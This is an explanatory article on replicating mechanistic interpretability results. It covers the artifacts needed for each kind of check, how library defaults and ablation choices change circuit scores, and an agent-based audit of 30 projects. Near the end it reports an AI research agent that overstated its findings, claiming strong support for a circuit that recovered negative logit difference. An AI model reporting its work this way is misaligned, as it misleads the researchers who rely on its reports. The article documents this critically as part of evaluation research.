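# Releasing code, checkpoints and trained dictionaries so that interpretability results can be replicated

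## What must be released for a claim to be checked?

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain how a neural network arrives at its outputs by studying the computation inside it. Most of the work concerns large language models, the networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model takes in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Engineers design the training procedure, but training sets the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine what the model does with an input. As a result, even the developers don't know in advance what method the finished model will use to complete a rhyme or refuse a request.

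A typical interpretability claim has the form "this part of this model does this job". *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) divides the work behind such a claim into steps: decomposing the network into parts, describing what each part does, and validating the description. Outsiders who want to repeat the validation need some of the study's artifacts, meaning anything the study produces or depends on that the researchers could share, such as code, weights, data and logs. Which parts of the claim they can test depends on which artifacts they get.

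### The basic terms

Nearly all language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token on its own. Each head and feed-forward network adds its output to a running list of numbers that the model keeps for each token.

Activations are the numbers a network computes internally while it processes an input. They change with every input, while the weights stay fixed after training. For the input "The capital of France is", the list of numbers that the tenth layer produces at the word "France" is an activation. Researchers read or replace activations with a hook, a piece of code attached to one point in the model. A hook on the tenth layer could save the "France" numbers to a file or overwrite them with zeros. Ablation removes the contribution of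 one part of the model by overwriting its activation with zeros, an average, or values from another input.

Activation patching uses the same trick to find out what a part causes. The researcher runs the model on "The capital of Italy is", saves one activation, then runs it on the sentence about France with the Italian activation in place of the original. If the model now answers "Rome", the replaced part carried information about the country. The usual measure is the share of the difference that the patch recovers:

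$$\text{recovery} = \frac{M(\text{patched}) - M(\text{France})}{M(\text{Italy}) - M(\text{France})}$$

Here $M$ is a score, such as how strongly the model prefers "Rome" to "Paris". If $M$ is −4 for the France sentence, +4 for the Italy sentence and +2 after the patch, recovery is 6/8, or 0.75. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that recovery can go far above 1 or below 0 when the denominator is close to zero.

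A circuit is a subset of a model's parts and connections that a researcher claims carries out one behaviour. The standard example is completing a repeated sequence: after "A B C A B", a model should predict "C". In small two-layer models, one attention head copies information about each token to the position after it, and another, the induction head, uses that copy to look up what followed "B" the last time. A circuit's faithfulness is how closely it reproduces the full model's behaviour when activations from some other input replace those of everything outside the circuit. Barez and colleagues estimate that a typical circuit explains 60–80% of the variance in behaviour, so a published circuit usually leaves a good deal unexplained.

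Single neurons make awkward parts, since one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Many researchers therefore train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, smaller kind of network that rewrites an activation $x$ as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large learned set:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

The $d_i$ are the directions, $b$ is a constant, and $f_i(x)$ is how strongly direction $i$ is present. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the size of the $f_i$, so most of them are zero for any given token. The learned set of directions is the dictionary, and each entry is a feature. If a feature's $f_i$ is above zero on "espresso", "latte" and "café" and almost nowhere else, a researcher (or, more often now, another language model) would label it "coffee".

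An SAE describes a state of the model but doesn't show how a layer turned its input into its output. A transcoder is a sparse network that imitates a feed-forward layer, so its features can stand in for that layer. For example, a transcoder feature might switch on when the layer receives "France" together with "capital" and then add "Paris" to the output, which would be a readable account of what the layer did. An attribution graph shows which features influenced which others on the way to one output. In this example, it would have an arrow from a "France" feature to a "Paris" feature.

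A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one point in training. With a checkpoint from every thousandth step, a researcher can find out when the induction head appeared. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run. Two SAEs trained on the same activations with different seeds start from different random weights and may well end up with different features.

### Four kinds of check

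Scientists have not agreed on names for the ways of checking a result. *Reproducibility in machine learning for medical imaging* (2022) notes that some authors have used "reproducibility" and "replicability" with opposite meanings. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020) treats writing new code for an old experiment as a test of whether the work is "robust", provided the data stay the same. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (2024) calls writing new code "replicability". It is simpler to name each check after what the checker does.

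A rerun means running the authors' own code on the authors' own materials. Success shows that these materials really do produce the reported numbers. It doesn't show that the numbers mean what the authors think, because a bug or a biased dataset will give the same wrong answer twice, as *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (2024) points out. Failure is harder to read. Wang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *ReproBridge*, model a rerun's result as

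$$Y = \mu + D + \varepsilon$$

where $\mu$ is the value a faithful run would give on average, $D$ is the shift from any departure from the intended procedure, and $\varepsilon$ is chance variation. One disappointing rerun cannot separate $D$ from $\varepsilon$, which is why they had five people rerun each experiment. Across 1,463 results from 36 machine-learning papers with public code, 70.3% of the published numbers were compatible with the reruns. Another 12.5% ran and gave an incompatible number. In 12.7% of cases the experiment would not run, because of missing artifacts, broken dependencies or faulty code, and 4.4% needed more computing power or access than the reproducers had. Only an incompatible number counts against the result itself; a run that crashes just shows that the release was incomplete. These figures cover machine learning in general, and they are probably flattering: Wang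 and colleagues had already dropped 14 of the 50 papers they sampled for missing code or artifacts, excessive compute or reliance on closed models.

A reimplementation means writing new code from the paper's description of the experiment and running it on the same model. This takes far more work than rerunning the original code. If it succeeds, the result doesn't depend on a quirk of the original code, and the written description is good enough to work from. If it fails, either program may contain a bug, or the paper may have left out a choice that matters, and nobody can tell which without the original code.

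In a reanalysis, the checker investigates a new question using the released model or data, or applies a new method to it. This can overturn a conclusion even when all the original numbers are correct. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) observe that in activation patching, measuring the effect in probabilities instead of logits (the raw scores from which a model computes probabilities) can flip the ranking of which parts of the model matter. Such a change tests a conclusion harder than a rerun does, and a conclusion that fails the test depended partly on the method.

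Replication in another model means repeating the study on a different model, either because the original is unavailable or to see how general the finding is. If the finding recurs, it becomes more plausible for the original model too. A failed replication is only weak evidence about the original, since the claim could be true there and false elsewhere. How much weight to give such a check depends on how similar models are internally. Barez and colleagues find decent evidence that models arrive at similar computational patterns, but much weaker evidence that they share the same internal representations.

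### Which artifact allows which check

*Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* sorts studies by what they share: a description alone, a description with code, a description with data, or all three. Interpretability research needs a longer list because it studies artifacts such as model checkpoints and trained dictionaries.

| Artifact | Checks it makes possible | What an outsider can do with it |
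|---|---|---|
| Final weights | Rerun, reimplementation and reanalysis on the same model | Read and replace activations, test circuits, train a new dictionary |
| Analysis code | Rerun; tracing why a reimplementation disagrees | See exactly which activation the authors changed, and by how much |
| Prompts and data | Rerun; reimplementation on identical inputs; reanalysis with another measure | Look for inputs that the authors left out |
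| Trained dictionary | Rerun and reanalysis of claims about one named feature | Run the feature on new text, raise it, ablate it |
| Dictionary training code | Rerun of the dictionary's training; replication in another model | Train again with a new seed, size or dataset |
| Training checkpoints | Reanalysis across training | Find when a feature or circuit appeared |
| Training corpus | Reanalysis of where a feature came from | Search the text that the model learned from |
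| Logs and seeds | Exact rerun | Separate chance from a changed procedure, and count unreported runs |

Most items in the table are of little use alone. Analysis code needs the model's weights to run, and a trained dictionary can't be used without the model whose activations it was trained on. Replication in another model is the exception, because a written description of the method can be enough, though code saves a lot of guessing.

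### One claim, artifact by artifact

Consider the claim "feature F in model M represents concept X, and raising F changes the model's behaviour". The best-known example comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024), which trained SAEs on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest of which had about 34 million features. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. The paper splits the claim into two statements that need separate evidence. Specificity means that X is reliably present in the text when F is active. Influence on behaviour means that changing F produces relevant changes in the output. To test specificity, the researchers had Claude 3 Opus grade roughly 1,000 activations of the feature from 0 to 3. Strong activations fitted the label, and weak ones shifted towards other San Francisco landmarks. To test influence, they clamped the feature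 to ten times its maximum value, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

Without the weights of M, an outsider can test neither statement about F itself. Anthropic keeps Claude 3 Sonnet proprietary, so *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) repeated the study on Llama 3.1 8B, a model with public weights, using public SAEs with about 32,000 features for each of its 32 layers. This assumes that different models form similar features, as Ronge and colleagues acknowledge. The basic result held. A coffee feature in layer 18 was active on coffee-related text in English, German and Japanese, and raising it changed the model's continuation of "My favorite drink is" from cocktails to coffee. But the method also mislabeled a feature in layer 29. Its automatic label was "references to coffee", yet it also fired on "coffin", and suppressing it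 made the model write "casket" instead. Only Anthropic can check whether the Golden Gate Bridge feature has a similar flaw.

If the weights are public but the analysis code is missing, "raising" a feature is ambiguous. Templeton and colleagues set a feature to a multiple of its maximum activation, while Ronge and colleagues describe adding a multiple of the feature's current value to that value. A coefficient of 10 means different things in the two studies, so a reimplementation from prose could easily test the wrong one. A single setting is also not much of a test. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) treats the usual procedure as one cell of a grid that varies both the strength of the intervention and what the researcher changes (one feature, several together, or a random direction of matched size). In that study, suppressing three features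 together reduced the models' answers on unrelated tasks to placeholder text, while suppressing a single feature at the same strength left those tasks intact.

If the prompts and data are missing, readers have to take the claim of specificity on trust. The grading covered only passages where F was active, so it doesn't show whether F activates whenever the text is about X. Templeton and colleagues say they had trouble measuring this rigorously. As a basic check, they confirmed that the feature fires on the first sentence of the Wikipedia article about the bridge in several languages. With the weights, the dictionary and a collection of texts about bridges, an outsider could test this much more thoroughly.

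The trained dictionary matters because F is defined only within it. An outsider who has only the weights can train a new dictionary, but it may not contain F. Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half of an SAE's features stay the same when only the seed changes, though frequent and clear-cut features tend to be stable. A new dictionary can therefore support the claim that the model has some feature for X without testing whether F represents X. The original dictionary also matters for checking what F leaves out. Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, and the remainder could contain information about the bridge.

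If the dictionary is public but its training code is not, the outsider can test F as thoroughly as anyone, but this leaves untested whether F is a property of the model or only of one particular run of dictionary training.

Checkpoints don't help to check this claim as worded, because it doesn't mention how F arose. The training corpus does help. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a translation model whose training text contains only male doctors and no other men. A neuron that is active for those referents could represent "doctor" or "male", and no example resembling the training text can show which. A researcher who has the corpus can see that the two concepts coincided and write inputs that separate them, instead of having to guess which concepts to separate.

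Logs and seeds matter mostly for checking claims that a feature influences a model's output. A single output, such as a model describing itself as a bridge, is striking but anecdotal. Records of every steering attempt would show how many prompts and steering strengths had no visible effect. Templeton and colleagues say they picked features with straightforward interpretations for the bridge demonstration, so it was not meant to estimate how often the method works.

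### Open weights, open data and open training code

People often call a model "open" when its developer has published only the final weights, as with Llama 3.1. With the weights alone, researchers can establish what a feature or circuit does in that copy of the model, but they can't trace a feature back to the text that produced it or find out whether the same model, trained again with another seed, would contain it.

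Open data means that the training corpus is public. A researcher can search it, but cannot repeat the training without the order of the documents, the learning rate and the other settings recorded in the training code. With the code but not the corpus, a researcher can train a model of the same design on other data, but the result will be a different model. To remove a set of documents or swap the seed, leaving everything else the same, and see how the model's internals change, a researcher needs both the corpus and the code, and enough computing power to train the model again. Sharkey and colleagues ask for models with open training data, repeatable training and several seeds.

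Dictionaries also have weights, data and code. For a published SAE, the weights are the SAE itself, the data is the text that researchers ran through the model to collect activations, and the code is the training script. The data can matter as much as the script. Lee and colleagues recount a case in which researchers used chat-formatted text to identify a feature for refusing requests, but the feature failed to generalise when the same model processed ordinary web text. Someone who has the SAE but doesn't know what text it was trained on would have no reason to expect this failure.

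### Why validation is weak

Sharkey and colleagues, who include researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Apollo Research, write that interpretability work has too often treated hypotheses as conclusions. For example, a researcher labels a feature after looking at the texts on which it is most active, then publishes the label with little attempt to refute it. Almost two years later, Barez and colleagues still list reproducibility among the field's gaps. Methods involve many settings, results vary a lot with factors that should be irrelevant, and authors often under-report how well their results reproduce. *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications* calls it unrealistic to expect people other than the authors to engage closely enough to confirm findings or discover their limits.

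Peer review doesn't reliably catch these problems. Lan and colleagues describe two credible-looking, peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same behaviour in a neural network. A third study found that each was partly right, and that the two results couldn't be compared directly because their experimental methods differed.

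## How can the software that reads activations change a result?

Some of the differences that make two studies hard to compare appear in neither paper because they come from a software library's defaults. Most researchers who study open models get them from Hugging Face, a company that hosts model weights and maintains Transformers, a library for running the models. Transformers makes it easy to access a model's weights but much harder to access its activations, so interpretability researchers use a second library on top of it, and that library can change the numbers they get.

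### Rewriting a model or wrapping it

TransformerLens, which Neel Nanda created in 2022, originally loaded models with HookedTransformer, which copied the Hugging Face weights into the library's own implementation of a transformer, with a hook point at every notable activation. The name `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre` referred to the activations entering the first layer, whether the model was GPT-2 or Llama, so a researcher could write an experiment once and run it on dozens of models. But this implementation is separate from Hugging Face's, and wherever the two compute different results, the researcher is studying a slightly different model from the one everyone else has.

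The release notes for TransformerLens 2.2.0 report much better accuracy across the board and urge everyone to update. Version 2.9.0 brought more fixes that moved models closer to their behaviour in Transformers, according to TransformerLens' *Releases*. If a paper names only "TransformerLens" without a version, readers can't tell whether its results were produced before or after those fixes.

NNsight instead runs the original Hugging Face code and reads or replaces values as the code produces them. For models too big for a researcher's own machine, it can do this remotely through a service called NDIF. The model behaves exactly as its developers published it, and any architecture on Hugging Face will work. Dumas describes two drawbacks in *nnterp* (2025). First, each architecture has its own names for its parts. The stack of layers is `model.transformer.h` in GPT-2 and `model.model.layers`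 in Llama, so an experiment written for one fails on the other. Second, any update to Hugging Face's code can break the experiment.

Dumas's library, nnterp, is a thin layer over NNsight that gives corresponding parts of more than 50 models the same names without changing the models' code. It works less well for intermediate values. To read attention probabilities (how much each token draws on each earlier one), nnterp has to hook a variable inside Hugging Face's code. The hook breaks if an engineer there renames the variable, and some models don't support it at all.

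### What TransformerLens does to the weights

Before version 3, TransformerLens altered a model's weights by default while loading them, in four steps meant to make the parts easier to interpret without changing the predictions. The derivations in TransformerLens' *further comments* show that the predictions stay the same, apart from rounding. But the steps change several other quantities that interpretability papers often report.

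The first step folds away part of layer norm. Every attention head and feed-forward network reads the model's running list of numbers, known as the residual stream, through this normalisation. For a list $x$, layer norm computes

$$u = x - \text{mean}(x), \qquad v = \frac{u}{\sqrt{\text{mean}(u^2)}}, \qquad y = v \odot w + b$$

where $w$ and $b$ are learned numbers and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The part that reads the list then computes $yW + B$ with its own weights. Substituting for $y$ gives

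$$yW + B = v\,(w \odot W) + (B + bW)$$

where $w \odot W$ means each row of $W$ times the matching entry of $w$. The library can therefore store $w \odot W$ and $B + bW$ as the part's weights and do without $w$ and $b$. The part's output is the same. The activation just after layer norm is now $v$ instead of $y$, so anyone who reads that point gets different numbers.

The division stays because it isn't linear, since doubling $u$ leaves $v$ unchanged. To add up the contributions of different heads, a researcher has to treat the divisor as a constant. That is mostly fine, according to the notes, but it deserves more thought when the circuit under study makes up a substantial fraction of the residual stream.

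TransformerLens next centres the weights that write to the residual stream. Layer norm starts by subtracting the mean, so if a head adds 5 to every entry of the residual stream vector, this has no effect on any later part of the model. Centring removes that component from the weights. Predictions stay the same, but the residual stream now differs from Hugging Face's, so an SAE trained on one version would receive shifted inputs from the other without raising an error. Llama and many newer models use RMSNorm, a variant that doesn't subtract the mean, so centring would change their computation.

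The third step centres the unembedding, the matrix that turns the final residual stream into one logit per token in the vocabulary. The model converts logits $z$ into probabilities like this:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Adding a constant to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by the same factor, so the probabilities don't change. TransformerLens uses this to give the logits a mean of zero. Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0. Their mean is 1, so centring turns them into 1, 0 and −1. The probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 in both cases, and the gap between the first two logits is still 1. But the first token's logit has halved, and the third token's has gone from 0 to −1.

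This matters for direct logit attribution, which splits a token's logit into the amounts that each part of the model contributed. Suppose in this example head A adds 1 to all three logits, and head B adds 1, 0 and −1. On the raw weights, the two heads get equal credit for the first token. After centring, A gets 0 and B gets 1, which is more sensible because A didn't favour any token. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* describes attributions from raw weights as "different (wrong)". If only one of two researchers centres the weights, they can report different contributions from the same head to the logit of "Paris", even if neither has a bug. If they report the difference between the head's contributions to "Paris" and "Rome", the constant cancels.

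Finally, TransformerLens folds the value biases. An attention head computes a weighted average over the tokens it attends to. Every item in the average includes the same constant (the value bias), and the weights add up to 1, so the head's output always includes a matching constant. The library moves these constants out of the individual heads and into one bias for the whole layer. This changes each head's output but not the layer's total output. Zero ablation, which replaces a head's output with zeros, therefore removes the head's constant in the original GPT-2 but not in the processed model. Mean ablation keeps the constant in both.

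TransformerLens also changes the input by default. It puts a beginning-of-sequence token in front of any string, even for models such as GPT-2 that were trained without one. Its reference page, *transformer_lens.HookedTransformer*, explains that heads often use the first position as a resting place and lose information from the token there, so adding a spare token seems to give better results. Someone who reimplements the study by feeding the bare text to the Hugging Face model will run a different input through equivalent weights, with every position off by one.

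### Why version 3 wraps the original model

In April 2026, TransformerLens stopped reimplementing each model architecture, which had been its founding design. Larson (2026), the project's primary maintainer, writes in *TransformerLens 3.0* that adding models had been its biggest pain point. Each new architecture took significant effort to implement, every divergence from the Hugging Face version was a hidden source of bugs, and support lagged behind the models people wanted to study. The new loader, TransformerBridge, runs the Hugging Face code inside an adapter that maps each architecture's parts onto a common set of components and attaches hooks with uniform names. It covered 48 architectures at release, compared with roughly two dozen model families when version 2 came out.

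TransformerBridge leaves the weights alone by default, so its logits should match Hugging Face's. It applies the old loader's four processing steps only if the user calls `enable_compatibility_mode()`. An old analysis moved to the new loader without that call will still run, but will give different attributions. The TransformerLens migration guide describes this new default as the biggest change in behaviour. Direct logit attribution needs the processed weights, while any comparison with Hugging Face's output needs the raw ones.

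HookedTransformer still works in version 3 of TransformerLens, but the maintainers intend to remove it in the next major version. Its acceptance tests currently don't run because of a fault in the testing setup, so according to the library's *Contributing* guide, changes to its internals are essentially untested at that level. Anyone who wants to rerun a study from 2023 is probably better off installing the version that the study used, if the authors recorded it.

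The same hook name can also return different activations in different models. In most models, several of the old hook names return the residual stream before attention. In architectures such as OLMo 2, which apply normalisation at a different place in the layer, those names return the residual stream after attention. A researcher who tries to replicate a GPT-2 finding in OLMo 2 by changing only the model's name could be patching a different quantity.

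### Faults that raise no error

Wrapping makes an experiment depend on code that somebody else maintains. In version 4.54 of Transformers, the layers of Llama and Qwen models began to return a bare tensor (an array of numbers) instead of a tuple, a container with the tensor as its first item. Code that takes the first item of a layer's output used to get the activations for every prompt in the batch. After the update, it gets only those for the first prompt, without raising an error. Dumas reports that the change caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments.

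nnterp caught it on the first day, because the library runs a few tests whenever it loads a model. They check that activations have the expected shapes, that attention probabilities sum to 1, that interventions change the output, and that skipping layers has the effects it should. Dumas describes them as sanity checks that can miss subtler bugs. There will be more such changes to catch: Hugging Face's *Transformers v5 release notes*, from January 2026, announce the first major release in five years, with 1,200 commits and reworked internals.

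An adapter can also configure the original model wrongly. TransformerLens' *Debugging Numerical Divergence* lists the recurring causes by frequency. The most common is a wrong setting for rotary position embeddings, which encode each token's position in the text. The next are a wrong number of key-value heads, which makes the model split the attention computation incorrectly, and a missing scale factor on the token embeddings in Gemma and T5. Missing caps on extreme logits or attention scores are less common.

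A small bug looks like rounding error. In 32-bit arithmetic, according to the guide, the wrapped and original models typically differ by less than 0.00005 in any logit, and a gap of 0.0001 or more is suspicious. To tell a bug from rounding, a developer runs both models again in 64-bit arithmetic, which carries about 16 significant digits instead of about 7. If the gap came from rounding, it shrinks by roughly eight orders of magnitude, say from $3 \times 10^{-5}$ to $3 \times 10^{-13}$. If it stays the same size, a bug caused it. The test is easy to run, and a replicator whose numbers are slightly off can use it before blaming the original study.

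Rounding does matter in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only the few sub-networks, or experts, with the highest scores. If two experts have nearly equal scores, a tiny rounding error can send the token to the other one, which makes the error much larger. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports that tests on the model Mixtral at half precision found a standard deviation of about 0.002 in the logit errors. It suggests skipping the weight processing or using more precise numbers.

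Batching can also change results. Prompts in a batch must have equal length, so software adds padding tokens to the shorter ones and masks them to stop the model from attending to them. If the mask or the position count is wrong, the padding affects the answer. *Batch vs single prompt outputs differ when using ReplacementModel*, by the user louislichen, reports that circuit-tracer, a tool for building attribution graphs, gave different results for a batch of prompts than for the same prompts run one by one. The user had already patched a similar fault in TransformerLens, and it reappeared in circuit-tracer. TransformerLens' source code now sends single and batched prompts through the same masked path during text generation, so that a prompt gives consistent results either way.

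The original models have this problem too, and a wrapper reproduces their faults exactly. In a Hugging Face forum thread, *Why do the value of logits change*, a user shows that Llama 3's logits for a prompt change when the prompt is batched with copies of itself. A 2026 *Bug Report* on Hugging Face describes a vision-language model whose output is corrupted when an image prompt is padded by seven positions on the left. Text-only prompts were unaffected at every length the reporter tried.

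### Choices that the code fixes and the prose omits

Even with a perfect copy of the model, a researcher has to decide exactly what to ablate and what to replace it with. The best-studied case is the indirect-object circuit, which Kevin Wang and four co-authors published in 2023. This set of attention heads in GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary", the name that appears only once.

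In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) break an ablation down into six choices. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two made all six choices the same way.

| Choice | Main options | Indirect-object study |
|---|---|---|
| Granularity | Layers, heads, neurons, sparse features | Heads |
| Component | Node (a part's whole output), edge (that output as one later part receives it), branch (a full path from input to output) | Nodes for the final score, paths for the search |
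| Value | Zeros, an average, the value from another prompt, noise | Average |
| Token positions | All, or only some | Only some |
| Direction | Damage a normal run, or repair a corrupted one | Damage a normal run |
| Set | The circuit, or everything outside it | Everything outside it |

The last two choices are different tests, although a good circuit gives the full model's answer in both. A researcher can run the normal sentence and ablate everything outside the circuit, or run a corrupted sentence and restore only the circuit. Restoring the circuit's parts in a corrupted run can also let information from the normal sentence leave the circuit along connections that the circuit doesn't include. Ablating the outside edges in a normal run blocks those connections.

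The original paper scored the circuit by the share of the logit difference it recovers:

$$\frac{F_{\text{correct}} - F_{\text{incorrect}}}{M_{\text{correct}} - M_{\text{incorrect}}} \times 100\%$$

$M$ stands for the full model's logits and $F$ for the logits with everything outside the circuit ablated. The result was 87%. Miller and colleagues then changed one choice at a time:

- Ablating edges instead of nodes gave substantially higher scores. With edges and specific token positions, which is the closest match to the circuit as its discoverers described it, the median was well over 100%.
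- Resample ablation, which takes the replacement value from a single other prompt, scored lower than mean ablation. The difference was statistically significant for nodes but not for edges.
- Ablating at every token position, ignoring the positions named in the circuit, also lowered the score.
- The score rose steadily with the number of prompts behind the average in mean ablation, and it was higher when the repeated name came first in the sentence's opening than when it came second.

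The order of averaging matters as well. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1. The original paper averaged first and then divided:

$$\frac{(3+1)/2}{(4+0.5)/2} = \frac{2}{2.25} = 88.9\%$$

Dividing first and then averaging gives

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{3}{4} + \frac{1}{0.5}\right) = \frac{75\% + 200\%}{2} = 137.5\%$$

Both numbers can fairly be described as "the circuit recovers X% of the logit difference on average." The second method gives a lot of weight to prompts on which the full model barely prefers either name, because the denominator is then close to zero, a problem Barez and colleagues warn about. These small denominators probably also explain why Miller and colleagues found a few prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent. Even without these outliers, the scores varied widely, so the circuit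 matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) scores the same outputs in another way. It averages first, but also subtracts the score of a fully ablated model from the top and bottom of the fraction. If that baseline were 1 in the example above, the circuit would score $(2-1)/(2.25-1)$, or 80%.

Miller and colleagues argue that often none of these settings is correct, because the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Their clearest evidence comes from Tracr, which compiles a known program into a tiny transformer, so the true algorithm is known. One such model outputs the proportion of x's seen so far. A connection from its input to an attention head carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every prompt. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the connection counts as part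 of the circuit, but resample ablation replaces it with identical information from another prompt, so the connection is unnecessary. An earlier study tested three circuit-finding algorithms, all based on resampling, against the circuit that zero ablation requires, and they appeared to fall short. When the algorithms were adjusted to work on edges and compared with the circuit that resampling requires, all three recovered it perfectly.

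The choice of ablation also matters for the indirect-object circuit. Mean ablation over similar sentences preserves whatever those sentences share, including the signal that the next word should be a name, while zero ablation removes that too. A circuit found with mean ablation therefore explains which name the model predicts, but not why it predicts a name at all.

Two other published circuits were also sensitive to the choice of ablation. For a small model that completes Python documentation, edge ablation gave much better scores with averages than with resampled values, so the discoverers might have trusted their circuit more or less depending on which they used. For Pythia 2.8B's recall of which sport an athlete plays, resampling from a player of a different sport reduced the circuit's accuracy to 0% because it feeds in a wrong answer, while replacing activations throughout the model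 with averages gives roughly the 33% expected from guessing among three sports. This doesn't refute the original claim, which was about where recall happens, not about a complete circuit. Miller and colleagues also released AutoCircuit, a library that implements mean, zero and resample ablation, so others can score a circuit under each.

### How the prompt gets corrupted

Activation patching needs a corrupted prompt, and *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compares two ways to make one. Gaussian noising adds random noise to the embeddings of the key words. Token replacement swaps those words for similar ones, such as "the Colosseum" in place of "the Eiffel Tower". An influential earlier study had used noise on GPT-2 XL and found that feed-forward layers around the early middle of the network recall facts. Zhang and Nanda got the same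 clear peak in patching effect near layer 16 with noise, but it was barely visible with token replacement. Across their settings, the peak was two to five times higher with noise.

On the indirect-object task, the two methods picked out different sets of heads, whichever score the researchers used. Noise also made one early head look harmful, although it helps with the task on normal sentences. The heads that copy the answer put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the correct name on normal sentences, but under noise they put 0.26 on the correct name and 0.21 on the other. Noise therefore seems to break the mechanism as well as remove the information, which may explain these results. The researchers call this evidence tentative and don't claim that results from noise are illusory.

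The choice of score can completely hide part of a circuit. Two heads in this circuit work against the right answer. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect lay more than two standard deviations from the mean, which for probabilities meant below −0.027. After token replacement, the model gave the original answer an average probability of only 0.03, and since a probability can't go below zero, no head could lower that average by more than 0.03. One of the two heads had an effect of −0.022 and went undetected. With logit differences, which have no such floor, they detected both.

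Zhang and Nanda recommend token replacement and logit differences wherever possible, while Miller and colleagues decline to name a single correct ablation. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because both groups worry about interventions that push a model into states it never normally enters, and a recommendation to avoid noise still leaves most of the six choices open. Either view still leaves a need to publish the evaluation code. When Zhang and Nanda patched single heads, they missed most of the circuit's answer-copying heads if they corrupted the repeated name, but found all three with almost every technique if they corrupted the other names. A replicator told only "we used activation patching" could easily conclude that the circuit was wrong.

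Papers still use different ablation methods. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) uses mean ablation, after early experiments in which activation patching made it easier to score well but produced unsatisfying circuits. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zero ablation, acknowledges that zero is an arbitrary value to the model, and repeats its main experiments using averages instead. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses resampling, and each of its 75 circuits outperformed all 100 random sets of edges of the same size. That comparison gives a score some meaning even when the ablation method is debatable.

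*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) distinguishes changes in a circuit that come from using a different sample of prompts to find it from those that come from changing the corrupted prompts or another setting. Larger samples reduce only the first kind of change. The study measures both kinds by rerunning the circuit search many times under controlled variations and checking how much the resulting sets of edges overlap.

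A setting can also affect models differently. *Circuit Condensation* (2026), which finds circuits by resampling, rescored some of them with averages. Its circuits for completing Python documentation scored 0.00 in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B but still 0.92 in Llama-3.2-1B.

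## Does released code reproduce the reported results?

Published evaluation code shows how the authors made the choices that their paper doesn't specify, provided that the code runs and does what the paper describes. The most direct test of this for interpretability is MechEvalAgent, a set of AI agents that read a project's report, inspect its code and run it. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) present it in *The Story is Not the Science*. It is built on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

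Bai and colleagues applied it to 30 interpretability projects. Ten are human-written public repositories behind research papers, such as ROME, a method for locating and editing facts in GPT models. An AI research agent produced the other 20. For ten of those, the agent received the goal and hypothesis of a known result, such as the indirect-object circuit, and had to design and run the experiments itself. For the other ten, it received an open question, such as how a model represents sarcasm.

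### What MechEvalAgent found

The system checks three things:

- **Coherence.** The code should follow the plan, the conclusions should match the recorded results, and the report should justify its choices and give some measure of uncertainty.
- **Reproducibility.** One agent runs the code block by block and checks that it computes what the project describes. Another repeats the experiment from the plan and code without seeing the report, so that it can't copy the reported numbers. Its results have to land within 5% of the originals.
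- **Generalisability.** An agent gets up to three attempts to find a new model and a new input on which the finding still holds. If the project proposes a method, the agent also tries it on a similar task. One working example is enough to pass.

Each checklist item is pass or fail. Bai and colleagues ran the evaluation three times and counted an item as passed only if it passed every time.

Over 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility item, and 80% failed at least one coherence item. The first figure shows that untidy or partly broken code is normal in these projects, not that nine in ten results are wrong. A project fails on reproducibility if one block of code crashes or repeats an earlier computation, and many crashes in the agent-written projects were early errors that the agent fixed a few blocks later. The human judges agreed with MechEvalAgent on the redundancy item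 only 30–40% of the time. Because an item must pass three times, one odd verdict is enough to fail it.

Some failures affected the results. In the indirect-object project, the agent wrote that the evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis, although its circuit recovered −4.2% of the model's logit difference, meaning that it gave the wrong name a slightly higher logit than the correct one. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent was repeating what it remembered of the published work. In another project, ablating the supposed circuit did only 0.73 times as much damage as ablating random parts. Among the human-written repositories, one lacked the code for two experiments that its paper reports, and another included a notebook that wouldn't open because of a missing bracket.

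| | Agent, known result | Agent, open question | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist items passed | 75.0% | 75.7% | 78.9% |
| Projects that passed the item on statistical uncertainty | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Agreement between MechEvalAgent and human judges | 86.4% | 80.5% | 80.5% |
| Average human time per project | 1.0 hour | 2.3 hours | 3.35 hours |

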